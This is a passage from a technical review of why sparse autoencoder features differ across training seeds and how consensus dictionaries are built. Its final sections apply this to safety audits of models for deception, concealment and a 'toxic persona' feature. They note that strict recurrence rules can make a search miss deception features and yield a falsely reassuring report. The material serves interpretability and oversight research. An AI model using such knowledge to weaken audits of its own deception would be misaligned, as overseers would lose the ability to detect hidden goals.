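Each SAE had between 38 and 106 features that jointly rebuilt v in this way, about 1% of the features that ever fired. At most 2.6% of these joint features recurred in another run. They are easy to mistake for the most important features in the model because removing just one of a pair can do more damage than removing both. If θ is 80 degrees, it leaves about eight times as much squared error, because the remaining feature's component along u is no longer cancelled. In five of the models, the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had a 5–11% chance of recurring in another run, compared with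 47–63% for the dictionary as a whole.

A penalty on the sum of activations should break the tie. The pair needs a total activation of a/cos θ, which is smallest when both features point along v. In the plane example, the penalty would favour run A, whose activations add up to 2.6 instead of 3. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

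The dominant direction explains only a small part of the disagreement across the whole dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training, the overall share of recurring features stayed between 44% and 68%. The penalty had a broader effect. On Pythia-1.4B, strengthening it raised the overall share from 63% to 79%, while the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction rose only from 22.8% to 23.4%. This suggests that many ordinary features fail to recur because several dictionaries are almost equally good, which may also be why L1 ReLU features usually recur more often than TopK features. However, the Pythia-1.4B result compares only two seeds, and the share leaves out features that never fire, so the penalty could have raised it partly by silencing features that wouldn't have recurred.

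### Splitting, absorption and curved concepts

Feature splitting happens when a general feature in a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE. If the seed affected which concepts split, a general feature in one run might have only partial counterparts in another. Li's experiments on image models are evidence against splitting as a major cause, because combining several features from the second SAE rarely produced a good replacement for the missing feature. They are not evidence against a change of axes, which preserves the sum of the features' contributions but not the contribution of any single feature.

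Feature absorption can occur when one concept always accompanies another. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives the example of animals and dogs. An SAE with a feature for each has to activate both whenever a dog appears. It can activate only one if it instead learns an "animal except dog" feature and a "dog" feature that includes what dogs share with other animals. If the seed affected which specific features absorbed the general one, the general feature would differ between runs.

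Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause. They compare their own results with a benchmark that measured when absorption increases:

| Change to the SAE | Absorption | Features shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer active features | Increases | Increase |
| Longer training | Increases | Increase |
| Wider dictionary | Increases | Decrease |

If absorption were the main cause, the number of shared features should fall in every row, but it falls only in the last. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that their test was not tuned for the MLP activations they trained on. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, because it compares trends from different sets of SAEs.

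Plascencia's simulation gives some further support. Plascencia varied the share of true features that belonged to a nested pair, in which the specific feature fires only when the general one does. Raising this share from zero to 100% had little effect on how closely the learned features matched the true ones. However, Plascencia didn't compare learned features across seeds.

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Suppose a model represented the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE could cover the plane of the circle with three features 120 degrees apart, since any point in it is a non-negative combination of two of them. A second seed could produce the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Every closest match would then have a cosine of 0.5, so no feature would recur, even though both sets of features can represent every point on the circle exactly.

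Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) on concept manifolds, which are concepts that occupy a curved or multidimensional set of activations. Bhalla and colleagues argue that these manifolds allow several valid sets of SAE features, so different seeds should be expected to give different features. Paulo and Belrose raise the same possibility but don't test it. This is a special case of the ambiguity over axes in which no single direction would be right, even in principle.

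### When training misses the answer

In Plascencia's simulation, a unique solution existed, but training didn't find it. The data combined 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time, which comfortably satisfies the spark condition. Plascencia trained 200 L1 ReLU SAEs, using 20 seeds in each of ten settings. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest learned feature ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the settings. The density of active features was also 10 to 28 times the true density. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, and another 3,300 runs with a more standard training procedure also failed.

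Nelson and colleagues found that the design of the SAE can prevent different seeds from learning the same features. On simulated data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, features from TopK SAEs trained with different seeds matched with an average cosine of only 0.61. Allowing negative activations raised this to 0.94, and a more powerful encoder, together with a penalty that pushes co-occurring features apart, raised it to 0.999. The true activations in this simulation could be negative, which put an ordinary TopK SAE at an unusual disadvantage.

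The same improvements didn't carry over to a language model. On Pythia-160M, the SAE with the more powerful encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of those tested (0.148, compared with 0.166 for TopK) but slightly worse agreement between seeds (0.80, compared with 0.81). Nelson and colleagues conclude that training is the main remaining barrier, but their result is just as compatible with the language model having no unique dictionary.

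### Are the recurring features the model's real ones?

The answer depends on which explanation is right:

| Why runs disagree | What a recurring feature would be | What a non-recurring feature would be |
|---|---|---|
| Too few features | Probably a real and fairly common concept | Possibly an equally real but rarer concept |
| Too many features | Probably close to a real feature | Possibly a near-copy of a real feature |
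| No preferred axes | A real direction, or one favoured by the training rule | One of many possible directions in a real region |
| Absorption | Possibly a concept with the same exceptions in every run | Possibly a concept with different exceptions in each run |
| Training misses the answer | A direction that training finds easily | A real feature or a mixture of several |

None of these explanations makes recurrence a reliable sign that a feature is real. The penalty that Delisle and Tan added made the top features of GPT-2 recur much more often without changing GPT-2 itself. Many of those features still pointed only partly along the dominant direction v, so the penalty had made the runs agree without reducing them to a single feature along v. Perfect training wouldn't remove the problem. Plascencia cites a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary contains the general feature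 and a blend of the two, so every perfectly trained SAE would learn the same blend.

A feature's failure to recur is equally weak evidence that it is not real. The 20 features in the simulated plane were real by construction, and Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by grouping data points on which only one unstable feature was active. For an auditor, the most worrying possibility is a shortage of features, because a real but rare concept, such as concealment, could then be missing from most runs.

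Suppose a concealment feature appears in run A but has no match in run B. Run B's SAE may lack the concept, or it may represent the same region with different axes. An auditor could distinguish these cases by measuring run B's reconstruction error along the feature's decoder direction, on the tokens where the feature fires. Compared with the error for shared features that fire equally often and strongly, this error should be unusually large if the concept is missing and about normal if only the axes differ. The group-level test by Gerasimov and colleagues can't show which explanation is right for an individual feature.

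Further training runs could distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the dictionary is too narrow, many orphans should have matches in a wider SAE trained from another seed. If several dictionaries are almost equally good, a small activation penalty should make more features recur with little loss of reconstruction, as it did on Pythia-1.4B. The error test requires only text on which the feature fires, not a new SAE, so an auditor could run it on every orphan that looks relevant to safety before deciding whether to discard it.

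## How is a consensus set built from several runs?

After matching features across several runs, an auditor still has to combine them into one list. Researchers use "ensemble" for three different ways of doing this. A union keeps every feature from every run. An intersection keeps only the features that have a match in all the runs. A pooled dictionary is a new SAE built from the features that recur most often. A union drops nothing, so it isn't a consensus set, but it shows how combining several runs affects an SAE's performance.

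### Keeping every feature

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of several SAEs, which they call naive bagging. In ordinary bagging, each model trains on its own random resample of the data. Here all the SAEs train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights. With J runs, the combined reconstruction is

ĥ = (1/J)(ĥ₁ + ĥ₂ + … + ĥ_J)

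Each ĥ_j is a weighted sum of decoder directions, so the average equals the output of one large SAE that contains every feature of every run and divides each activation by J. This works as a soft vote, because if all eight runs have a copy of a feature, the copies together add its usual contribution, while an orphan adds only an eighth of what it did in its own run.

The expected squared error of the average is

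error = B + V/J

where V is the variance of the reconstruction from seed to seed and B is the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many seeds. Gadgil and colleagues also tried boosting, in which each SAE trains on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, and a single wide SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble. They tested ensembles of eight on three models, including GELU-1L, a one-layer model, and trained every SAE on 800 million tokens.

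| Model and SAE type | Measure | Single SAE | Eight averaged | Eight boosted | One wide SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L, ReLU | Explained variance | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| | Stability score | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Explained variance | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| | Stability score | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.204 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.948 |
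| | Stability score | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.268 |

Averaging improved reconstruction on all three models, but by very different amounts. Putting the measured errors for one and eight SAEs into the formula gives V as 18% of a single SAE's error on GELU-1L, 29% on Pythia-160M and 77% on Gemma-2-2B. Most of a single SAE's error on Gemma-2-2B therefore depended on the seed. Averaging eight runs already removes seven eighths of V, so further runs would add little.

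Gadgil and colleagues measured stability by repeating each procedure five times and averaging each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other four repeats. Ensembles score higher because each of their features is compared with features from 32 other SAEs instead of four. The higher score doesn't mean the features themselves are more reproducible, since averaging reconstructions doesn't change any feature.

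The comparison also puts the wide SAE at a disadvantage. Gadgil and colleagues set its number of active features to match that of the boosted ensemble, and denser SAEs generally have fewer recurring features. Its score of 0.204 on Pythia-160M is barely above the 0.16 to 0.18 that random directions would score with between 100,000 and a million candidates. The low score is probably due more to density than to width.

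Taking the union of several runs gives an auditor a better chance of finding a good feature for a given concept. On Gemma-2-2B, Gadgil and colleagues picked the one feature that best separated positive from negative product reviews. It classified 88% of reviews correctly when chosen from eight runs, compared with 80% when chosen from a single SAE. Average accuracy also rose on the other three datasets they tried, though on the smaller Pythia-70M all the gains were within the margins of error.

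The averaged ensemble did worse than a single SAE on a test of removing features. The test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the features most closely tied to one category of text and checks whether a classifier for that category loses more accuracy than classifiers for other categories. On Pythia-160M, the ensemble scored 0.016, compared with 0.264 for a single SAE, and it also did much worse on the other two models where Gadgil and colleagues ran the test. They blame redundant features for such drops. If each concept has eight copies, deleting 20 features may remove only two or three concepts, and deleting one copy leaves seven eighths of that concept's contribution in place.

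The damage doesn't always occur. In a related test, Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 gender-related features from a classifier that identifies people's professions. On Pythia-70M, averaging lowered the score for three of the four pairs of professions and made no difference for the fourth. On Pythia-160M, it raised the score for all four. Still, an auditor who wants to suppress a concept has good reason to merge the copies first.

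### Why boosted SAEs can't vote

Boosting gave the best reconstruction on every model, and it largely avoids redundant copies. It trains the first SAE on the activations h, the second on the remainder h − ĥ₁, the third on what is left after both, and so on, then adds up all the reconstructions. But because each SAE after the first depends on the earlier ones, the members can't provide independent evidence for a feature.

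Suppose the first SAE is an L1 ReLU SAE that has learned a concept's direction exactly. The penalty shrinks an activation that should be a to a − α/2, which leaves α/2 in the remainder. Gadgil and colleagues use the same penalty in every round, so if the second SAE had the same feature, its loss along that direction would be

(α/2 − z)² + αz = α²/4 + z²

This is smallest at z = 0, so leaving the feature off is optimal for the second SAE. A concept that the first SAE learned perfectly should therefore be missing from all the later ones. If an auditor counted how many of the eight boosted SAEs contained each feature, the best-learned features could have the lowest counts.

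Labels from the boosted SAEs fit this division. In Gadgil and colleagues' examples from Pythia-160M, a feature in the first SAE fires on programming terms in general, and one in the last SAE fires on specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

An auditor could instead train several boosted ensembles from different seeds and compare the first SAE of each, which is an ordinary comparison between seeds. Comparing the second SAEs would be harder to interpret, because each would have trained on a different remainder.

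### Keeping only what every run contains

The simplest intersection starts from one run, the anchor, and keeps the features that have a match in every other run. An auditor could define a match by Li's removal test instead of cosine similarity. This would give a shorter list, because many pairs that match by cosine similarity fail the removal test.

Requiring a feature to appear in every run becomes stricter as runs are added. If a feature from one run reappears in each other run with probability p, and the runs are independent, it appears in all R runs with probability p^(R−1). A feature with p = 0.95 meets the requirement 90% of the time with three runs, 63% with ten, and less than 1% with 96. With enough runs, the requirement would exclude features that almost always recur. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by counting a feature as stable if it matches in at least 91 of 95 comparisons,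 which allows up to four absences.

An intersection is only a list of features, whichever rule produces it. The original SAE's encoder learned to use these features alongside the ones the intersection drops, so an auditor who wants a complete reconstruction has to train something new.

### Building a new SAE from the best-supported features

Gerasimov and colleagues do this with GPT-2. Their procedure has five steps:

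1. Train several SAEs from different seeds and collect all their decoder directions, each with length 1.
2. Go through the features in order, from the first feature of the first run to the last feature of the last run. Add a feature to the pool if its cosine with every feature already there is below 0.7, and otherwise skip it as a duplicate.
3. Estimate each pooled feature's reappearance probability from the share of runs that contain a match for it, again at a cosine of 0.7.
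4. Keep the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities, the same number as in each original SAE.
5. Use them as the starting point for a new SAE and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. Each original SAE trained on a billion.

A small example shows how the steps work. Suppose runs A, B and C have four features each:

- A1, B1 and C1 have cosines of 0.95 with one another.
- A2, B2 and C2 have cosines of 0.85 with one another.
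- A3, B3 and C3 lie in one plane at angles of 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The cosine is 0.77 between A3 and B3 and between B3 and C3, but only 0.17 between A3 and C3.
- A4, B4 and C4 have no counterparts.

All the other cosines are 0. Going through the runs in the order A, B, C gives this pool:

| Run | Added to the pool | Skipped as duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1, A2, A3, A4 | None |
| B | B4 | B1, B2, B3 |
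| C | C3, C4 | C1, C2 |

The pool has seven features instead of the union's twelve. A1 and A2 have matches in both of the other runs, so their estimated probability is 1. A3 and C3 each match only B3, so their estimate is 0.5. The estimate for A4, B4 and C4 is 0. A new SAE with four features would start from A1, A2, A3 and C3.

### How well the pooled SAE works

After tuning, the pooled SAE on GPT-2 explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE given the same extra training. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that stability needn't worsen reconstruction, though they claim this only for dictionaries pooled from several runs.

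Two comparison dictionaries help show how much of the pooled SAE's good reconstruction came from choosing recurrent features. One used the least recurrent features in the pool and reconstructed worse than even an SAE tuned for the same 2 million tokens from random starting weights. The other sampled the pool uniformly and came close to the baseline, so the pooled SAE's result is only weak evidence that ranking features by recurrence is better than picking them at random.

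Gerasimov and colleagues also ran four tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks:

| Test | What it measures | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well the single best feature detects a concept | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | How well a feature's written explanation predicts where it fires | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | How far deleting 20 features removes an unwanted cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
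| Targeted probe perturbation | How selectively deleting 20 features affects one category | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE does slightly better at detecting and explaining concepts and slightly worse when the tests delete features. The differences are small, and the published scores have no margins of error. The pooled SAE's score on targeted probe perturbation fell by only about a sixth, compared with more than 80% for the averaged ensembles of Gadgil and colleagues on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The experiments used different models, but the smaller drop is what one would expect if removing duplicates solved most of the redundancy problem.

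The pooled SAE also contains less stable features. An ordinary SAE in this experiment had about 8,600 stable features, and other runs contain mostly the same ones, so pooling probably adds few more. Nearly half of the 16,384 places must then go to features that are missing from a fair number of runs. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' result before tuning, where the least recurrent features selected had a reappearance probability of around 0.3. An auditor who wants only well-supported features should set a minimum reappearance probability and keep however many features meet it.

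Tuning weakens the consensus further. The additional training moved some features to directions with lower reappearance probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction, which is reasonable, since the training loss rewards only reconstruction. But a feature that many runs supported when it was added to the dictionary can lose that support during tuning. An auditor should therefore match the tuned features against the original runs again before labeling them.

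Ideally, the second matching would include one or two runs not used to build the pool, because features chosen for recurring in a few runs will have recurred partly by chance. With four source runs, for instance, a feature from one run with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has a one in eight chance of matching in all three others. A more demanding test would be to build two pooled SAEs from separate groups of runs and match them with each other. Gerasimov and colleagues had enough SAEs for this but don't report doing it.

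### What the anchor and the order decide

In the small example, the intersection depends on which run is the anchor. Starting from A gives two features, A1 and A2, because A3 has no match in C. Starting from C also gives two, but starting from B gives three, because B3 matches both A3 and C3.

The anchor matters less when researchers want only a percentage. Paulo and Belrose used each of their nine SAEs in turn as the anchor and averaged the results, and Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their main measurement with five anchors. A list of features can't be averaged. An anchored list also leaves out any feature missing from the anchor, so a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.8 has a one in five chance of being excluded before any comparison.

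Pooling avoids that problem because a feature can enter from any run. But the order of the runs then has some of the influence that the anchor had. If the example starts with run B, the pool adds B1, B2, B3 and B4. It then skips both A3 and C3 as duplicates of B3 and ends with six features instead of seven. B1, B2 and B3 all have an estimated probability of 1, and the fourth place goes to an arbitrary choice among B4, A4 and C4, none of which recurs in another run. Starting with B therefore raises the number of unanimous features from two to three and replaces one partly supported feature with an orphan.

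The order of the seeds is arbitrary, so an auditor's conclusions shouldn't depend on it. The auditor can check this by shuffling the runs and rebuilding the pool, which requires no new training. A feature whose counterpart appears in the pool after every shuffle is safer to rely on than one that appears only when a particular run comes first.

### Chains of matches

Both problems in the example come from the chain A3–B3–C3, in which the neighbours match but the ends don't. Chains are possible because a cosine threshold limits each step but not the total distance. If A3 and C3 each have a cosine of c with B3, the angle between them can be up to twice the angle of each step, so

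cos(A3, C3) ≥ 2c² − 1

At c = 0.7 the right-hand side is −0.02, so the ends can be at right angles. To guarantee that the ends also reach 0.7, c must be at least √0.85, or about 0.92. Chains should therefore be rare among tightly matched features and more common among those near the threshold, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't report how many chains their pool contained.

One-to-one pairing can still give inconsistent matches across several runs. The Hungarian method could pair feature X of the first run with Y of the second, and Y with Z of the third, but pair X with a feature other than Z when it matches the first and third runs directly. *Model Merging* (2026) raises the same difficulty for whole neural networks, and asks how to align a collection of them consistently without depending on an arbitrary anchor.

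A precise definition of consistency comes from *Synchronisation of Partial Multi-Matchings via Non-negative Factorisations* (2018). Imagine a master list, or "universe", of distinct features, and assign each feature of each run to one entry on it. The matches are consistent if some assignment makes two features match exactly when they have the same entry. Let W be a matrix with a 1 for every pair that matches (including each feature with itself) and a 0 for every pair that doesn't. The condition is then

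W = UUᵀ

where U has one row per feature, one column per entry on the master list, and a single 1 in each row. For A3, B3 and C3,

| W | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No U can produce this matrix. A3 and B3 would need the same entry, and so would B3 and C3, so A3 and C3 would also share it and their 0 would have to be a 1. An auditor can therefore detect chains from the matches alone, but still has to decide how to handle them. Requiring every pair in a group to match would reject the group in the example, while accepting any chain would treat A3 and C3 as one feature even though they are almost perpendicular.

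A method from genomics offers a compromise that doesn't depend on the order of the runs. *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* describes factorising the same data from many random seeds, scaling every component to length 1, and pooling them all. The method then discards components whose average distance from their nearest neighbours in the pool is too large.

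For directions of length 1, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 1.4), or about 0.77. Using two neighbours and that cut-off on the example gives:

| Features | Average distance from the two nearest neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, C1 | 0.32 | Kept |
| A2, B2, C2 | 0.55 | Kept |
| B3 | 0.68 | Kept |
| A3, C3 | 0.98 | Discarded |
| A4, B4, C4 | 1.41 | Discarded |

The filter keeps B3, the middle of the chain, and drops both ends, regardless of which run comes first. The auditor would still have to merge the remaining copies. Nobody seems to have compared this filter with first-come pooling on SAEs, though the comparison would need only the decoder directions of existing runs.

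### One threshold for two jobs

The cosine threshold also affects which features are kept. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 splits the chain in the example into three unmatched features, and every anchor then gives the same two unanimous features. At 0.9, the group A2, B2 and C2 also splits, leaving only one unanimous feature.

The pooling procedure uses the same threshold to remove duplicates and to count votes. A loose threshold is defensible for checking whether another run found a similar feature, but it is riskier for removing duplicates, because the pool may discard a feature that is distinct. Suppose every run has one feature for lying and another for joking, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 between them. Both recur in every run, but the pool keeps only the one that comes first. An auditor who searches the new dictionary for the other might conclude that it did not recur.

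A stricter duplicate threshold, such as 0.9, would keep both features. It would also let in more near-copies, which would take up places in a fixed-size dictionary and bring back some of the redundancy that weakened the averaged ensembles. For a safety-relevant feature, the auditor can avoid this trade-off by checking the skipped duplicates by hand before relying on the feature's absence from the final dictionary.

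## What does an audit gain and lose by keeping only recurring features?

Keeping only recurring features gives the auditor a shorter list. Whether this improves the audit depends on what the discarded features do in the model and on whether the auditor wants to show that something is present or that it is absent.

### How much the model relies on each group

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features on GPT-2 by masking them, or setting their activations to zero before the decoder computes the reconstruction. They measured how much explained variance dropped. They also replaced GPT-2's own activation vector with the masked reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

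Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so masking equal numbers would remove more activity from the stable group. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking 100 stable features removes about 0.44 active features per token, while masking 400 unstable ones removes about 0.72. The difference in frequency alone would justify a ratio of only 2.4, but stable features also have more of the very strong activations, and the higher ratio partly offsets that. The researchers averaged over ten random samples of each size and repeated the test with the masked reconstruction rescaled to its original length, in case a shorter vector was causing the damage.

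Masking the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and made next-token prediction only modestly worse. Masking stable features hurt both measures far more, even though only a quarter as many were masked. An auditor who drops the unstable features therefore loses little of what the SAE captures about ordinary text.

An audit that kept only features found in at least 95% of runs would discard much more than the unstable features. In these SAEs, 64 features are active on each token. About 8,550 stable features, which each fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, account for roughly 38 of the 64, and about 1,600 unstable features account for roughly 3. The other 23 or so must be features that recur in some runs but not reliably. Nearly nine tenths of the discarded activity would come from this middle group, which Gerasimov and colleagues did not mask.

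Averages over ordinary text can also hide the cases an audit is meant to find. If a feature mattered only when the model was concealing something, removing it would hardly change the average next-token loss, even if it was crucial in those cases. Random samples can miss exceptions, such as the features that jointly rebuild GPT-2's dominant direction. Few of these features recur, but removing just one can do great damage.

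Recurring features also tend to persist from one layer to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues matched each GPT-2 layer's features to the next layer's and found that stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a counterpart. This is extra evidence that stable features reflect the model, since the next layer's SAE trains on different activations. The evidence is mild, though, because each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers share much of their content.

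### An error that explanation scores miss

The best evidence for requiring recurrence comes from the GPT-2 with random weights, which has no learned features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the architecture and all the SAE settings the same. They call this test a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds, yet many of the features still got high scores for their automatic explanations.

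A language model reads texts on which the feature fires and writes a short description of the feature. Using only that description, it then predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each of a set of new texts. The explanation score is the share of correct predictions.

High scores are easy to get on this test. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe their setup, 12 of the 14 test texts for each feature were selected by its activations and only two at random, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.86. That is higher than the average of 0.82 that they report for an ordinary SAE. A stricter test might better distinguish the trained model from the random one. But the problem probably isn't limited to this setup, because Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Heap and colleagues (2025) that also found plausible explanations for SAEs trained on random transformers.

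Checking whether features recur across seeds would have immediately flagged the randomly initialized GPT-2. The check is weaker evidence about a single feature in a trained model, because a feature found in only one run may represent a real concept that the other runs happened not to learn.

### What the rule discards

Paulo and Belrose scored explanations of features on Pythia-160M, using equal numbers of texts on which each feature did and didn't fire, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the features scored above 0.80. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored highly.

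Two orphans from their table show what an auditor might lose. One fires on definite articles and other words common in legal and formal documents, such as disclaimers and licensing terms. Its explanation scored 0.91, but its match in the other seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and seemed to fire on punctuation and short connecting words. The other orphan fires on abbreviated names of places and institutions, usually in legal citations, and its explanation scored 0.85. Its match had a cosine similarity of 0.44, and the match's explanation, "Punctuation marks", scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

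Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs because they had a high score in one seed and a low score in the other, so they are not typical. Most features with poor matches had low or middling scores. But the examples show that a second run can lack a clear counterpart to a specific, readable feature.

On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mostly respond to spelling and formatting. They searched the explanations that scored above 0.7 for particular words:

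| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones include the phrase "no longer" and words that express uncertainty. Perfect explanation scores, which a model couldn't easily get by always answering "yes", were about 4.5 times as common among stable features. Dropping unstable features therefore looks like a smaller loss, because few audits depend on a feature for words beginning with "Tor". However, the language model that writes the explanations may describe the spelling when it can't work out what a feature's texts have in common, so some features with these labels could represent a subtler concept.

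A consensus rule could also remove rare concepts in particular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, reports that rare or context-specific features vary substantially across seeds, while frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. This fits the GPT-2 results, where unstable features fire less often.

Yet frequency is a poor guide to whether an individual feature is stable. Lim and colleagues tested how well it separates stable features from unstable ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70m and 0.49 on GPT-2. The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with the averages of 0.44% and 0.18%, but a few features that fire very often can raise an average without making the typical stable feature fire more often. The two studies also used different layers, widths and training text.

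Their test also left out features that fired fewer than 100 times, so it doesn't show whether a very rare concealment feature would recur. The relevant frequency is how often the concept appears in the text used to train the SAE, not how often the model misbehaves. Novels and news reports contain plenty of lying, so a general deception feature might be common enough to recur even if the model almost never deceives anyone. A feature for the model hiding its own reasoning would probably be much rarer.

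### Do safety-relevant features recur?

No published study appears to have tested whether safety-relevant features recur across SAE seeds. The main studies report the share of features that recur in whole dictionaries, and their examples concern grammar, spelling and legal citations.

The closest result comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which uses SAEs to sort a model's reasoning into types. The researchers trained an SAE with five different seeds on one layer of ORZ-7B, a reasoning model, and paired the features one to one. On average, 14 of the 15 pairs (93.3%) had a cosine similarity above 0.7. But each SAE had only 15 features and worked on whole sentences, which the paper notes is far from the large dictionaries in which Paulo and Belrose found instability. The result is somewhat encouraging because it shows that broad categories of behaviour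 can recur, but SAEs this small can't show whether rare features do.

The "toxic persona" feature described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is a good candidate for a proper test. It comes from an SAE trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the pre-training text, the feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it responds most to those that try to give the assistant a different persona. It was also the most effective feature for steering the original model towards misalignment.

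The steering result, like Anthropic's suppression result, holds whether or not another SAE contains the feature. But an auditor who planned to monitor the model with this one feature would need to know whether a second SAE has one such feature, several narrower ones for different kinds of character, or nothing similar. Narrower features would suggest that the single feature covers some kinds of harmful character poorly.

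### Showing presence and showing absence

An auditor who claims that a model represents the idea of being tested needs only one good feature to support the claim. The main risk is that the feature is an artifact of one autoencoder's training run. Finding it again in runs with other seeds strengthens the claim by making an artifact less likely.

Now suppose the auditor claims that a model has no feature for deceiving its users. The main risk is that such a feature exists and the search missed it. Every additional run is another chance to find it, so the auditor should search the features from all the runs. Keeping only the features that appear in every run makes the search weaker than searching a single SAE.

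Let p be the chance that any one run contains the feature, and suppose the runs are independent. With R runs, the union contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R and the intersection with probability p^R. For five runs:

| Chance in one run (p) | Union of five | Intersection of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 77% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 23% | Under 0.1% |

A feature with a 30% chance of appearing in each run would almost certainly be missing from the intersection, and so from the auditor's report. In its Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic found that none of the features that changed over training were related to deception or secrecy. If the search had been restricted to recurring features, the same finding would have been easier to reach and less informative. A developer who wanted a reassuring report could get one by setting a strict enough rule for which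 features count as recurring.

Auditing the union takes more work because it contains far more features. In the nine Pythia-160M runs, the 35% of each SAE's features with no match elsewhere add up to about 103,000, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. Searching that many labels for anything that sounds like deception will produce false leads, and the auditor would have to check each lead by reading the texts on which the feature fires and testing what happens when the feature is removed. If the feature did not recur, that would be a reason to treat the lead with caution, but not to drop it.

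Even a large union of features from different seeds can't prove that a model lacks a concept, because SAEs may hardly ever learn that concept. Auditors also have to recognise a feature when it is present, and its label may not be good enough for that. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It suggests that the automatic labels may miss the relevant features, or that strategic deception may arise from computations spread too widely for any one feature to capture. Training SAEs from more seeds would do little about either problem.

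An auditor who knows what to look for and has labelled examples may not need a dictionary. They can instead train a probe, a simple classifier, directly on the model's activations, so the result doesn't depend on an SAE's seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which plain logistic regression beat probes built from SAE features, even with little data or noisy labels. It also cites a similar finding by Google DeepMind on a safety-relevant task. Probes could therefore recover some of what a consensus rule loses, but they can't help with concepts the auditor hasn't thought of, and a list of features is most useful for finding those.

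### Mistakes that every run shares

If the runs could not have produced different errors, recurrence does not strengthen the claim that a feature is present. In the main studies, the runs share their training text, SAE design and usually data order. If one of these pushes every SAE towards the same misleading feature, training more seeds will reproduce it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a genuine feature recurs in every run, while a misleading one recurs in each new run with probability q. Suppose also that a share s of misleading features come from a common bias and therefore always recur. After matches in m other runs, the odds that the feature is genuine have risen by a factor of

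1 / (s + (1 − s)qᵐ)

With q = 0.2 and s = 0.1, one match multiplies the odds by 3.6, two by 7.4 and four by 9.9. The factor can't exceed 1/s, which is 10 here, however many seeds are used. The values of q and s are invented, and nobody has measured s for real SAEs.

The results from the random GPT-2 are some evidence that s is not close to 1. SAEs trained on it used the same text, design and loss as those trained on the real model, but few of their features recurred. Li's control with random Gaussian vectors also supports this, because matching the broad statistics of the activations produced almost no interchangeable features. The text and SAE design are therefore not enough to produce widespread recurrence without something the model has learned.

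An SAE's sparsity rule and training text can still affect which learned directions recur. Switching from TopK to L1 ReLU raised the share of stable features on GPT-2 from 52% to 81%, and since the model was identical, the difference must come from the SAE. Another possible example is the blend of two nested concepts that every well-trained SAE would learn. An auditor could check for such effects by matching features between SAEs trained with different sparsity rules and on different texts. A feature that recurred despite both changes would be less likely to depend on either one. The studies discussed here compare the share of stable features under different sparsity rules, but they don't report how many individual features recur from one rule to another.

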